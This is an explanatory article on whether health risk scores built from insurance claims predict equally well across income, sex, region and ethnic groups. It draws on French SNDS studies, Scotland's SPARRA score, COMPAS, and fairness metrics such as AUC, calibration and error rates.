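| Model | Death | First hospital stay, average of 147 disease groups |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's disease indicators | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| Two illness indices | 0.760 | 0.667 |
| Illness indices and amount of care | 0.784 | 0.711 |
| 300 numbers | 0.807 | 0.746 |
| BEHRT-SNDS | 0.822 | 0.765 |

To predict death, every model except BEHRT-SNDS trained on data from 30 million people. For hospital stays, the first three trained on data from only 10 million, so some of the 300-number model's lead in predicting hospital stays comes from extra data.

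More data helped less with predicting death than with predicting hospital stays. Going from 1 million to 30 million people raised the AUC for death by 2 points for the 300-number model and by 1.5 points on average for the simpler models. Across the models, going from 1 million to 10 million added about 1.3 points, while going from 10 million to 30 million added only 0.25. BEHRT-SNDS was trained on 50 million people. Its training took about 12 days, so the researchers didn't repeat it on smaller samples, and we can't tell how much of its lead comes from its design and how much from the additional people.

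### Adding incomes to the claims

The researchers used EDP-Santé to compare income groups. It is built on a panel that began in 1968 and now follows people born on 16 particular days of the year, about 4.4% of the population. Birthdays are almost unrelated to wealth, so the sample should include rich and poor people in their true proportions. Tax files provide each person's living standard, which is household income adjusted for the number of people who share it.

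DREES linked this panel to the SNDS partly to see whether a national health strategy was reducing social inequalities. Dubost and Leduc estimate one of these inequalities, the gap in life expectancy. In 2012–2016, a 35-year-old man among the richest 5% could expect to live 13 years longer than one among the poorest 5%. For women the difference was 8 years.

The test covered 1.5 million people aged over 40, who represent 35.4 million residents of France. For each person, the researchers drew one or two random dates between mid-2018 and mid-2022 and used the models to predict death within the following year. Of the resulting 2.83 million observations, about 45,300 (1.6%) were followed by a death within that year. None of these people had been in the training data, which excluded people with their birthdays.

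Comparing income groups fairly requires a correction for age. The models predict best for people aged 40 to 70 and get steadily worse from 70 to 100, probably because very old people differ less from one another in their risk of dying. Poor people die younger, so more of their deaths happen at ages at which the models predict well.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 before age 70 and 0.72 from 70 on, for rich and poor alike. If 40% of deaths among the poor and 15% among the rich happen before 70, averaging the AUC over each group's deaths gives 0.77 for the poor and 0.74 for the rich. The model would seem to predict better for the poor, although it predicts equally well for both groups in each age range.

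The researchers avoided this by giving both groups the same age weights:

AUC(g) = Σₐ wₐ × AUC(g, a)

Here AUC(g, a) is the AUC for income group g in the five-year age band a, and wₐ is that band's share of all deaths in the population. Most deaths in France happen after 75, so the result mainly describes old people. The gap could be larger or smaller in a prevention programme for people in their fifties.

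### The size of the gaps

The 3.8-point difference reflects how well the model ranks pairs of people from the same income group and age band, where one of the two died within the year. For every 1,000 such pairs, the model gives the survivor the higher risk score about 38 more times in the poorest tenth than in the richest.

This figure is for the 300-number model. The researchers report that their other models also predicted death better for people with high living standards, but they don't say by how much.

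The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was significant when the researchers recalculated the results on 500 random resamples of the data. They resampled observations rather than people, and most people contributed two observations, so their margins of error are probably a little too narrow. But each tenth of the population had about 4,500 deaths on average, which is enough to measure an AUC to within about a point.

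The gap between rich and poor is also more than twice the gain from using a more complex model. On the same people, the stratified AUC was 0.755 for the simpler model, based on illness indices and amount of care, and 0.770 for the 300-number model, a difference of 1.5 points.

The models also predicted death better for women than for men. After correction for age, the difference was 1.8 points for the 300-number model and 2.8 for the simpler one.

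Accuracy differed little between most mainland regions. The best results, in Occitanie and Île-de-France, were less than a point above those in Grand Est and Pays de la Loire. Occitanie has one of the higher poverty rates in mainland France, so accuracy doesn't simply follow a region's income. Hauts-de-France was a point below Grand Est, and the overseas departments were 3.6 points below it.

The overseas departments are poorer than the mainland, so they could account for some of the income gap, but probably not much. Even if one in ten people in the poorest group lived overseas, a shortfall of 3.6 points there would lower the group's average by only about 0.4 points.

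### What age and sex alone would show

A model that doesn't use care records can help test whether those records cause the income gap. The researchers included a baseline that predicts death from age and sex alone. Its AUC is above 0.5 in this comparison because each group contains both men and women, and because exact age still helps predict death within a five-year band.

If the baseline's advantage for the rich is as large as the full model's, the care records are probably not the main cause of the gap. If the baseline predicts equally well for every income group, the gap must come from what the full model learns from the care records. The researchers plot the baseline's performance for each income group but don't discuss whether it rises with income.

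The life expectancy figures suggest that sex should, if anything, be more useful for ranking poor people than rich people. Being rich adds 13 years to a man's life expectancy and 8 to a woman's, so the difference between men and women is five years larger among the poorest than among the richest. If sex is more useful for ranking the poor, the gap in predictive performance between rich and poor people of the same sex could be even larger than 3.8 points.

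### A lower AUC doesn't always mean more missed deaths

Haugomat and colleagues warn that better predictions for the rich could widen health inequalities, because a programme would target them more accurately. This is plausible, but an AUC can't establish it. The AUC for poor people compares them only with each other, so it doesn't show whether their scores are too low compared with those of the rich. The researchers report no false negative rates or calibration by income.

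An AUC can also differ between groups even when the score gives everyone their true risk. This could happen, for example, with two groups of 10,000 people of the same age.

| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk of death | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Risk for everyone else | 0.5% | 1% |
| Deaths within a year | 145 | 370 |
| AUC of the perfect score | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| False negative rate with a threshold of 5% | 31% | 19% |

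In this example, the AUC is 3.4 points lower in the poorer group, which is almost as large as the real gap. Most of the rich people are very healthy, so the few sick ones stand out. More of the poorer people are sick, which makes it harder to tell who will die. Yet the score misses a smaller share of deaths in the poorer group, while producing many more false alarms.

The researchers also caution that AUC tends to be higher for rare events, even when those events are no easier to predict in any useful sense. At a given age, death is rarer among the rich, so AUC may be higher for them even if their deaths are no easier to predict.

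They also give a reason to trust stratified AUC. When they ranked their models by how efficiently a screening programme could use them, 91 to 92% of the rankings agreed with those based on stratified AUC. But they compared different models on the same people, not one model across groups with different death rates.

### Do poor people leave less informative records?

The explanation that matters most for national claims data is that poor people's records are less informative. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for the gap between men and women, which is that women may have more contact with the health system and so leave clearer records.

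Poor people may not have shorter records than rich people, because they are more often ill. They may have many GP visits and hospital stays but fewer visits to specialists and dentists, which the models use to help predict some diseases.

If differences in records cause the gap in accuracy between rich and poor, the gap should shrink among people who have had similar amounts and types of care. EDP-Santé has the data needed for this comparison. The result would need careful interpretation, because a poor man with as many specialist visits as a rich man may be sicker if he waited longer before going.

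Checking calibration can't show whether a model ranks a group's members badly because their records are low-quality or because, as in the table, the records are perfect but the people are harder to rank. In either case, the model can get the group's average risk right and still be unable to rank its members.

To separate the two, researchers need a measure of health that doesn't come from the claims. The medical examinations in CONSTANCES could provide one, but participation is voluntary, and the people who see doctors least may be the least likely to volunteer.

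EDP-Santé has a similar weakness, since its income comparisons leave out people without an identity number or a tax record. If sparse records make predictions worse, leaving these people out probably makes the accuracy gap between rich and poor look smaller than it is.

### Do they die of less predictable causes?

The researchers mention violent and accidental deaths as one reason their models do worse for men. Earlier claims contain no sign of a future car crash, for example. If poor people more often die this way, a model could rank them less accurately even if everyone had equally good records.

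A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.80 for deaths from illness and does no better than chance for other deaths. If u is the share of deaths that nobody could predict, then:

AUC = (1 − u) × 0.80 + u × 0.50

Each percentage-point increase in the share of deaths that are unpredictable lowers the AUC by 0.3 points. A gap of 3.8 points would require that share to be about 13 percentage points higher among the poor than among the rich. Accidents, suicides and other external causes make up only about 7% of all deaths in France, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They could more plausibly explain the 1.8-point gap between men and women, which would require a difference of 6 percentage points in the share.

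External causes could still matter a good deal for people in their forties and fifties, who are more likely than old people to die from them. If these causes are the main reason for the gap, the gap should be largest at those ages and nearly disappear when researchers count only deaths from illness.

The linked causes of death make this test possible in principle. In 2020, Dubost and Leduc reported that the SNDS contained them only for 2013 to 2015, so the test would need causes of death for the later years that the predictions cover.

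Some deaths from illness are also hard to predict, and here the two explanations overlap. If a man dies of a first heart attack after years without seeing a doctor, his death seems unpredictable, but a doctor who had measured his blood pressure might have expected it. An analysis that counted only deaths from illness would still include him, though the model would have predicted his death badly because he had not received care.

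### Did the test itself create part of the gap?

The EDP-Santé test used much longer histories than the models were trained on. The training histories began in January 2018 and ended between mid-2018 and mid-2020, so they covered six months to two and a half years. The test histories began in January 2010 and covered eight and a half to twelve and a half years.

Longer histories contain more information, but they can also mislead a model trained only on shorter ones. One of the five sets of weights used to compute the 300 numbers counts every past event fully, however old it is. A woman who collects one medicine a month would have 6 to 30 of these events in a training history and 102 to 150 in a test history. The decision trees may therefore treat her as taking far more medicine than she does.

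The results fit this idea. The 300-number model's stratified AUC was 3.7 points lower in EDP-Santé than in the main test data, while the AUC of the model based on illness indices and amount of care was 2.9 points lower. The simpler model uses rates of care per unit of time, which don't automatically grow as the history gets longer. But the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, EDP-Santé covers residents, while the main data cover everyone who used French health insurance.

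This drop can contribute to the income gap only if it was larger for poor people. It might have been, since chronic illness is more common among the poor, and people with chronic illnesses build up the most events over 12 years. This explanation is the easiest to check, because researchers could delete everything before 2018 from the test histories, run the same models again and see whether the gap shrinks.

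### Would a bigger model close the gap?

In the 2024 slides *Machine learning for health*, Varoquaux describes two situations. In the first, the people in the training data differ from those the model will serve, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk in both groups. A flexible model with enough data can handle this. In the second, something that affects who gets into the data also affects the relationship the model is trying to learn. Varoquaux warns that more data and bigger models won't solve this problem.

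Poor people in the SNDS may simply have different illnesses from rich people, in which case a larger model should learn to predict those too. But some may be sick and unable to get an appointment. If a sick man's claims are as sparse as a healthy man's for this reason, adding millions of similar histories won't help the model tell them apart.

Replacing the simpler model with the 300-number model reduced the gap between men and women from 2.8 points to 1.8, which gives some reason for optimism because the group with the worse predictions gained more. The researchers don't report whether the income gap also shrank, or how large it is for BEHRT-SNDS, which was trained on data from the most people. If the income gap gets smaller with each better model, scale is part of the solution, but if it stays at about 4 points, the problem probably lies in the records or in the deaths themselves.

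A newer French model could help answer this. *From Panel Data to Token Sequences* (Tayebjee, 2026) presents a transformer from the national statistics office, trained on the SNDS histories of 70 million patients. It predicts the next medical event and when it will happen. For death within a year, a simple classifier built on this model reached an average precision of 0.63, compared with 0.20 for one that used only age and sex. Average precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, averaged over possible thresholds.

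Tayebjee tested the model on a million patients who were not in its training data, but reports only overall results. The model uses only two personal characteristics, sex and year of birth. A companion model of students' paths through higher education also uses their parents' occupation, so researchers can study how social background affects its predictions. A similar study of the medical model would need a sample that links health claims to social data, such as EDP-Santé.

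### What the French project planned next

DREES and Inria have planned to compare a predictive model with the simple rules that health campaigns use now, such as inviting all women aged 50 to 74 for breast cancer screening. According to an internship offer from their joint project, *Équité et performance prédictive du ciblage des campagnes de prévention*, the intern would apply both to EDP-Santé and compare how often each selects people from different social groups.

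The plan also addresses two questions that the AUC gap doesn't answer: whether the two methods find future patients equally well in every group, and whether differences in selection reflect people's health or their habits and access to care. As of December 2026, DREES and Inria don't seem to have published the results of this comparison.

Such a comparison would be closer to a real decision than a test on deaths. Haugomat and colleagues call for separate checks of each proposed use. The gap could be quite different for diabetes or breast cancer, where the label depends on who is diagnosed.

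## Can a well-calibrated score still miss more patients in one group?

A well-calibrated score can still miss far more patients in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 140 people in each group will fall ill within a year. A perfectly calibrated score gives them the risks in this table, and a programme calls everyone whose risk is above 30%.

| | First group | Second group |
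|---|---|---|
| People with a 50% risk | 200 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 800 with a 5% risk | 900 with a 10% risk |
| Future patients | 100 + 40 = 140 | 50 + 90 = 140 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 140, or 29% | 90 of 140, or 64% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 860, or 11.6% | 50 of 860, or 5.8% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The score misses more than twice as many future patients in the second group, although both groups are equally ill and every risk in the table is correct.

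Less informative records can produce exactly this result. Imagine that the two groups are really alike, with 200 people at a 50% risk and 800 at a 5% risk in each. In the second group, half of the 200 have records that look like those of the healthier 800. Some of them may be like Odile, whose psychiatric visits researchers can't link to the rest of her record. The model can't tell these 100 people from the other 800, so it gives all 900 their average risk:

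(100 × 50% + 800 × 5%) / 900 = 10%

An auditor who checks calibration will find that 10% of these people fall ill, as predicted. The labels are accurate and the score doesn't underestimate the second group's average risk, but it can't identify 100 of the people who most need a call.

The threshold determines which group has a higher share of its future patients missed. If the programme lowered it to 7%, it would call everyone in the second group and miss nobody there, while still missing 29% of future patients in the first. It would also call 860 people in the second group who were not going to fall ill.

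### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over this problem is about COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

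Both sides could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short identity. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are real cases, and the prevalence p, the share of the whole group who are cases:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N, of whom pN are cases. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the cases, so there are (1 − FNR)pN true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who are not cases gives the FPR.

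In the opening example, p is 14% and the PPV is 50% in both groups. The identity then reduces to FPR = 0.163 × (1 − FNR), so the group in which the score finds a larger share of the cases must also have a higher rate of false alarms. But the error rates don't have to differ between the groups. If the two groups' records were equally good, the groups could have the same PPV, FPR and FNR.

An imperfect score with the same PPV in two groups cannot also have the same error rates in both if prevalence differs. Suppose 14% of one group and 7% of another fall ill, and a score has a PPV of 50% and a false negative rate of 30% in both. The false positive rate must then be 11.4% in the first group and 5.3% in the second. Giving the second group the same error rates as the first would lower its PPV to 32%. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared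 with 39% of white defendants, so an imperfect score with equal PPVs could not have had equal error rates.

People sometimes conclude that a calibrated score can never have equal error rates when prevalence differs. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that this is wrong, because calibration doesn't require equal PPVs. For example, the score could work like this:

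| | 14% fall ill | 7% fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 196 people with a 50% risk | 155 people with a 32% risk |
| Not flagged | 804 people with a 5.2% risk | 845 people with a 2.5% risk |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The score is calibrated in both groups, and at a 30% threshold its error rates are the same in both. At a 40% threshold, it would flag nobody in the second group and miss every case there. When prevalence differs between groups, a calibrated score can't have the same distribution in both groups among people who later develop the condition and also among those who don't, so its error rates can match at some thresholds but not at every threshold.

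### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, using routine national records of hospital care, prescriptions and long-term conditions, not insurance claims. GPs in Scotland use the scores to plan care for people at high risk, and have sometimes received incentives to review patients with scores between 40% and 60%.

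*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) tested version 3 on 4.3 million people. It used each person's score for 1 May 2016 and counted an emergency admission or a death within the next year as the outcome. Version 3 dates from 2012 and is probably still in use. Its successor, which uses more complex machine learning, was due by 2024, but the developers' undated project page (Vallejos Group, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*) still lists it as coming soon.

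Version 3 covers all children under 16 and everyone aged 75 or over. People aged 16 to 74 get a score only if they have had earlier contact with the health system. Someone like Lucas, who hasn't seen a doctor for four years, may have no score, and we can't tell from the study how well SPARRA would work for him.

The researchers compared men with women, people aged 65 and over with people aged 25 and under, and the most deprived fifth of areas with the least deprived. They also compared white with non-white people, urban with rural areas, and the mainland with the islands. Age, sex and deprivation are inputs to the score, but ethnicity and location are not.

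The score was well calibrated in most groups. It may have overestimated risk for young people, though this result was uncertain. The AUC was 0.77 in both the most and the least deprived areas, 0.76 for older people, and 0.71 for young people.

Errors differed much more. Thoma and colleagues measured them from the point of view of a GP who already has the scores. Their "false negative rate" is the share of unflagged people who go on to have the outcome, which statisticians call the false omission rate. In the opening example, this is 5% in the first group (40 of 800 people) and 10% in the second (90 of 900). Their "false positive rate" is the share of flagged people who don't have the outcome, or 1 − PPV. In the example, this is 50% in both groups.

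The researchers drew these results as curves covering every possible threshold, so the sizes of the gaps below are approximate.

| Comparison | More false alarms among flagged people | More missed cases among unflagged people | Largest gap in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 and under | 65 and over | Over 10 points |
| Deprivation | Least deprived | Most deprived | 4 points |
| Ethnicity | Non-white | White | 5 points |
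| Urban or rural | Rural | Urban | 1 point |
| Mainland or islands | Islands | Mainland | Under 1 point |

The false omission rate rises with a group's overall risk, so the second row doesn't by itself show that SPARRA overlooks sick people in poor areas. If the threshold were 99%, almost nobody would be flagged, and the rate would be roughly the share of the group who have an emergency admission or die. People in the most deprived areas tend to have higher scores, so a larger share of those below any high threshold will end up in hospital.

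A group can have a higher false omission rate and a lower false negative rate at the same time, as the poorer group did in the earlier example with perfect scores.

The false alarms have a similar explanation. When a score is calibrated, the share of false alarms among flagged people is one minus their average risk. Fewer people in well-off areas have very high scores, so the people flagged there tend to be closer to the threshold, and a larger share of them turn out not to need hospital care.

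The ethnicity results are much less reliable. About 11% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and they were much older than average. The score was about right for the population as a whole but underestimated risk for both white and non-white people, so it must have overestimated risk for people whose ethnicity was missing. This may be because some of the ethnicity data came from hospitals, so people who were admitted were more likely to have an ethnicity on record.

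Many of the people in the study's non-white group are probably white. The data classify 22% of the people in the study as non-white, and 29% of those on the islands, but in Scotland's 2011 census about 4% of people belonged to a minority ethnic group. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how SPARRA works for ethnic minorities.

### What explains the Scottish differences?

Thoma and colleagues used causal methods to find out where the differences came from, starting with why some groups had higher scores. They matched each person in one group with someone in the other who had the same history of hospital care and prescriptions, then compared the two groups' scores. Any remaining difference had to come from age, sex, deprivation or group membership itself.

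The widest gap between white and non-white people in the share below a given score shrank from about 20 percentage points to about 2. The widest gap by deprivation only halved, from about 30 points to about 15. People in the most deprived areas were younger on average, which should have lowered their scores, so the researchers conclude that the deprivation index itself raised them.

This means two people with identical records can get different scores because one lives in a poorer area. The difference could help someone whose illness is missing from the records, though it may seem unfair. If people in deprived areas go into hospital more often than their records suggest, a score without the index would underestimate their risk.

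The researchers then adjusted the error rates so that each pair of groups had the same mix of ages, sexes and levels of deprivation. This is similar to the age correction in the French study. The adjusted false omission rate for a group g is:

Σₐ P(outcome | g, a, not flagged) × P(a | not flagged)

Here a is a combination of age, sex and deprivation, and the second term is that combination's share of all unflagged people.

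The urban–rural gap in missed cases shrank from about 1 point to less than half a point, so it was largely due to differences in who lives in each place. The gap between the mainland and the islands grew to about 1.5 points, with unflagged islanders less likely to have the outcome than unflagged people on the mainland of the same age, sex and level of deprivation. Islanders may be healthier, but the label could also play a part, because a doctor on a small island may treat someone at home whom a doctor in Glasgow would send to hospital. SPARRA's label would then make the islander look healthier.

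The adjustment hardly changed the differences in false alarms. It also can't account for factors missing from the data, such as smoking, so it narrows the possible causes without identifying them.

Some patients in the study had scores below 10% but still ended up in hospital or died. Among these missed cases, accidents, self-harm, assaults and complications of treatment were especially common causes in men, young people and people from the most deprived areas. Digestive problems were also hard to predict, while admissions for lung disease were easier. Some of the missed admissions in poor areas therefore had causes that could not be predicted from medical records, even with better data on these patients' care.

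### How a lower AUC changes who gets selected

Petersen and colleagues studied what happens when a score ranks some groups less accurately and a service selects the people with the highest scores. They predicted whether a doctor would diagnose someone with major depression, using data from a national register, probably Denmark's, rather than insurance claims. The data covered people aged 15 and over from 2000 to 2018.

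The researchers built two samples of about 240,000 people, one for training and one for adjusting and testing the model. Half the people in each sample had a diagnosis. The model used decision trees and information such as age, income, education, marital status, region and whether the person lived alone, but no medical history.

They then checked 886 groups, defined by up to three characteristics at once, such as older immigrant women. Calibration was very good overall, with a typical error of less than 1 percentage point, although some small groups did worse. But the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. Each group had at least 2,000 people in the test data, so chance could shift an AUC by perhaps 0.02 or 0.03, which is too little to explain a range of 0.15.

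People in groups with a low AUC tended to get scores closer to the average, so fewer of them reached a high threshold. Those groups were under-represented among the people selected. Petersen and colleagues measured this by dividing a group's share of the people selected by its share of all real cases:

representation = (group's share of people selected) / (group's share of cases)

In the opening example, the second group has half of the cases but only 100 of the 300 people above the 30% threshold. Its representation is 33% / 50%, or 0.67. At a threshold of 7%, 1,000 of the 1,200 people selected would be from this group, raising its representation to 1.67. A lower AUC therefore puts a group at a disadvantage mainly when a service can help only a few people, so it has to set a high threshold.

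The AUCs vary partly because of how the researchers defined the groups. A model that relies on age, income and living arrangements has little information to distinguish between people when everyone in a group is old, poor and living alone. Medical records would add information, so the gaps could be smaller. The samples also had a much higher rate of depression than the general population, so the scores aren't real-world risks, and a diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor. The study is good evidence that calibration can hide large differences in accuracy, but those differences may not be the same size in a score built on claims.

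### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Thoma and colleagues argue that Scotland shouldn't change the SPARRA score to equalise errors between groups, because this would make it worse at predicting admissions without any obvious gain in public health.

They support this with a proof. Suppose a GP can help a fixed number of patients and wants to include as many as possible of those who will be admitted to hospital. If the score is calibrated, the GP should choose the patients with the highest scores, whatever group they belong to, because replacing anyone above the cut-off with someone below it lowers the expected number of admissions among the patients chosen.

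In the opening example, equalising the false negative rates would mean finding fewer future patients overall. With 300 calls, a programme can reach everyone with a 50% risk and find 150 future patients, 100 in the first group and 50 in the second. To equalise the rates, it would have to move about 83 calls from people with a 50% risk in the first group to people with a 10% risk in the second. It would then find about 58 future patients in each group, which is 42 fewer in the first and 8 more in the second, for a total of about 117.

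In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly against judging health scores by their error rates. As in net benefit, they weigh the benefit of treating someone who will develop the disease (B) against the harm of treating someone who won't (H). Treatment is worthwhile when a person's risk is above H/(H + B), and this threshold is the same for every group if B and H are. Lowering it for one group means treating people who can expect more harm than good, which leaves the group it was meant to help worse off.

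Researchers tested this on American insurance claims from about 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had commercial insurance or private Medicare plans. The models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease. Doctors use this risk to decide who should take statins. The estimated risk ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients. The ordinary model found the largest share of future cases among Black patients and the smallest among Asian patients. It also raised the most false alarms among Black patients.

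The researchers then trained models with a penalty for unequal error rates. A strong penalty made the rates nearly equal by pushing everyone's score towards the average. AUC, calibration and net benefit got worse in every racial and ethnic group. A mild penalty did little harm and improved calibration. But once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for poor calibration, no penalty gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

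This is strong evidence against one way of equalising errors, but it has limits. More than 80% of the patients dropped out before ten years without a recorded event, for example because they left their insurance plan or started a statin, so the researchers had to give extra weight to the remaining patients. They also assumed that the claims recorded heart disease equally well in every group. A score can be calibrated for its label and still underestimate one group's needs, as the American cost algorithm did.

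The argument for comparing error rates is that they affect how much future patients benefit from a score. Chouldechova calculated how a score affects defendants when a high rating brings a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For a programme that helps people, the same calculation uses false negative rates. In the opening example, a future patient has a 71% chance of a call in the first group and a 36% chance in the second. If a call adds one healthy year on average, future patients in the second group gain about a third of a year less than those in the first because of their group's records.

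Pfohl and colleagues would reply that false negative rates can differ even when the score equals each person's true risk, as in the example of the richer and poorer groups. This is correct, so unequal error rates alone don't prove that a score is unfair.

But the defence that people at the same risk get the same treatment holds only for risk as estimated from the records. In the second group, 100 people with a true risk of 50% have a score of 10%, so the programme treats them like much healthier people. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold can be misleading when the model misses differences like this, and that a calibration check won't reveal unequal accuracy. Petersen and colleagues therefore want a fair score to separate cases from non-cases similarly well in every group, as well as being calibrated.

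The argument about harm is also stronger for some programmes than for others. Someone who takes a statin unnecessarily risks side effects, so lowering the threshold for a group can hurt people in that group. An unnecessary phone call from a nurse mostly costs the health service money. Pfohl and colleagues accept that when a service has too few places for everyone who would benefit, a shared threshold can leave one group with more unmet need than another. They think patients and others affected should have a say in how services handle this.

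On the evidence so far, forcing error rates to be equal looks like a poor goal, but a large difference between groups is a good reason to look for its cause. Changing the score will mostly make it less accurate if risk really is spread differently in the two groups, but if the cause is poor records, better records can help without losing accuracy. Suppose the second group's records became as informative as the first's. The programme would then have 400 people with a 50% risk. If it picked 300 of them at random, it would still find 150 future patients, but now about 75 would be in each group.

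## Can unequal errors be detected and corrected?

Researchers can detect unequal errors only if they know which group each person belongs to, and claims data contain little on income, education or ethnicity. Once they find a difference in errors between groups, they can choose among several statistical corrections. Each correction addresses a particular fault, so they also have to work out what caused the difference, which is usually harder than finding it.

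### Finding the groups

The most accurate solution is to link claims to each person's own social data, as EDP-Santé does. But EDP-Santé covers only about 4.4% of the population, so it has few cases of rare diseases.

A deprivation index covers almost everyone in mainland France, but it describes municipalities and not people. Many poor people live in average areas, and some rich people live in poor ones, which makes differences look smaller than they are:

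measured gap = (share of poor people in deprived areas − share in well-off areas) × true gap

Suppose a score misses 50% of future patients who are poor and 30% of the others. If 40% of future patients in deprived areas are poor, compared with 5% in well-off areas, the score misses 38% of future patients in deprived areas and 31% in well-off areas. Comparing areas would show a gap of 7 percentage points, although the gap between poor people and others is 20. Scotland's SPARRA score had the same AUC in the most and least deprived areas, but this doesn't rule out a difference between rich and poor people.

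The third option is to use insurance category. French claims record who has the top-up insurance for people on low incomes, which describes the person rather than the neighbourhood. But people have to apply for it, so poor people who never apply are counted as better off. They may well also be people who rarely see a doctor, in which case the comparison would leave the people with the sparsest records out of the poor group.

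### What French law allows

Ethnicity also raises a legal problem. France's Constitutional Council ruled on 15 November 2007 that studies of diversity, discrimination and integration may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race, according to Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, a French government explainer.

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, explained what this means for workplace surveys in its draft recommendation, *Projet de recommandation Enquêtes de mesure de la diversité au travail* (2024). Employers can ask staff where they and their parents were born, what nationality each of them had at birth, and how staff think other people see them, but can't ask staff to choose an ethnic group from a list. CNIL adopted the final version, *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), in April 2025.

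These recommendations don't cover health data. France's data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, with exceptions, including one for health research that follows its own set of rules. In slides for a conference at the national statistics office, Jugnot (2016) argued that French law had never imposed an absolute ban, and that statisticians now regularly collect data on national and geographic origin.

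Place of birth therefore seems to be the safest legal way to test a French score. The panel behind EDP-Santé distinguishes people born in France from those born abroad, so researchers could compare the score's errors between the two groups. This would still miss the French-born children of immigrants. Parents' place of birth would include them, and France's 2025 census asked for it, but the question is controversial. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, supports surveys on discrimination but opposes putting this question in the census. *Recensement 2025* (Silberman and Jugnot, 2025), published in the group's magazine, discusses the change.

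### A Korean test by type of insurance

*Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (Lee and Jun, 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from insurance category alone. Lee and Jun used insurance claims from a sample of about 10% of older South Koreans to predict hyponatraemia, low blood sodium that makes older people more likely to fall. They tested their models on 648,586 people aged 65 and over in 2019, of whom 686 had a recorded case by the end of the year.

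The claims don't include income, so the researchers used Medical Aid, the programme for the poorest, as a stand-in. These are the AUCs of their best model:

| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.746 |
| National Health Insurance | 0.747 |
| Medical Aid | 0.669 |
| Aged 75 and over | 0.675 |
| Most other illnesses | 0.665 |
| Frailest | 0.69 |
| Most medicines | 0.696 |

The gap between the two types of insurance is 7.8 points, about twice the French income gap for predicting death. The comparison is rough, because the French researchers corrected for age and the Korean ones did not. The Medical Aid group had only 82 cases, so the true gap could plausibly be between 2 and 14 points.

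Lee and Jun doubt that poverty itself is the cause. The model also did worse among the oldest, frailest and sickest people, and they think people within each of these groups are too alike for the model to rank well. People on Medical Aid were 1.8 times as likely as those with health insurance to have a recorded case, which fits this explanation. Comparing Medical Aid patients with other patients of the same age and frailty would help test it. If the model still ranked the Medical Aid patients less accurately, similarity in age and frailty could not explain the whole gap.

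The model's average predictions were far too high at first because the researchers had trained it on a sample in which 20% of people were cases. After correcting this, they concluded that calibration held in every group. That is a generous reading, because the corrected score still predicted about 1.5 times as many cases as occurred among people aged 65 to 69.

The researchers left formal fairness measures, such as equal error rates, for later work. Those measures matter here because the researchers suggest that doctors could test low-risk patients less often. At the threshold they examined, the score missed 37% of recorded cases. If it missed a larger share of cases among people on Medical Aid, the policy would take tests away from the poorest patients who needed them.

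A score below the threshold is also less reassuring than it looks, because 99.95% of people below it had no recorded case, compared with 99.89% of everyone.

With 82 cases, the margin of error for a false negative rate of 37% would be about 10 points either way. The full national database should contain about ten times as many cases, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

But more claims data would not fix the label. Korean claims don't include sodium levels, so Lee and Jun counted a case when a doctor recorded the diagnosis or prescribed one of two specific treatments. Anyone who was not tested counts as healthy. The researchers also excluded people with no prescription in the previous five months, so their evaluation leaves out many people who get the least care.

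### How often do developers check?

Lee and Jun did more than most to check for unequal errors. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on heart disease and 22 on Covid-19, and found no formal fairness metrics in any of them. Developers fairly often compared AUCs between groups but rarely discussed what a difference would mean for patients.

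The review covers only two diseases, and its searches date from November 2023. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the TRIPOD+AI guideline has since made fairness part of what developers should report. The review is too old to show whether developers follow the guideline.

A check can also give false reassurance. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic data for 16 diseases, so they knew the true cause of every gap. They point out that the same clean result can appear when there is no gap, when the group is too small to reveal one, or when the audit examines the wrong variables.

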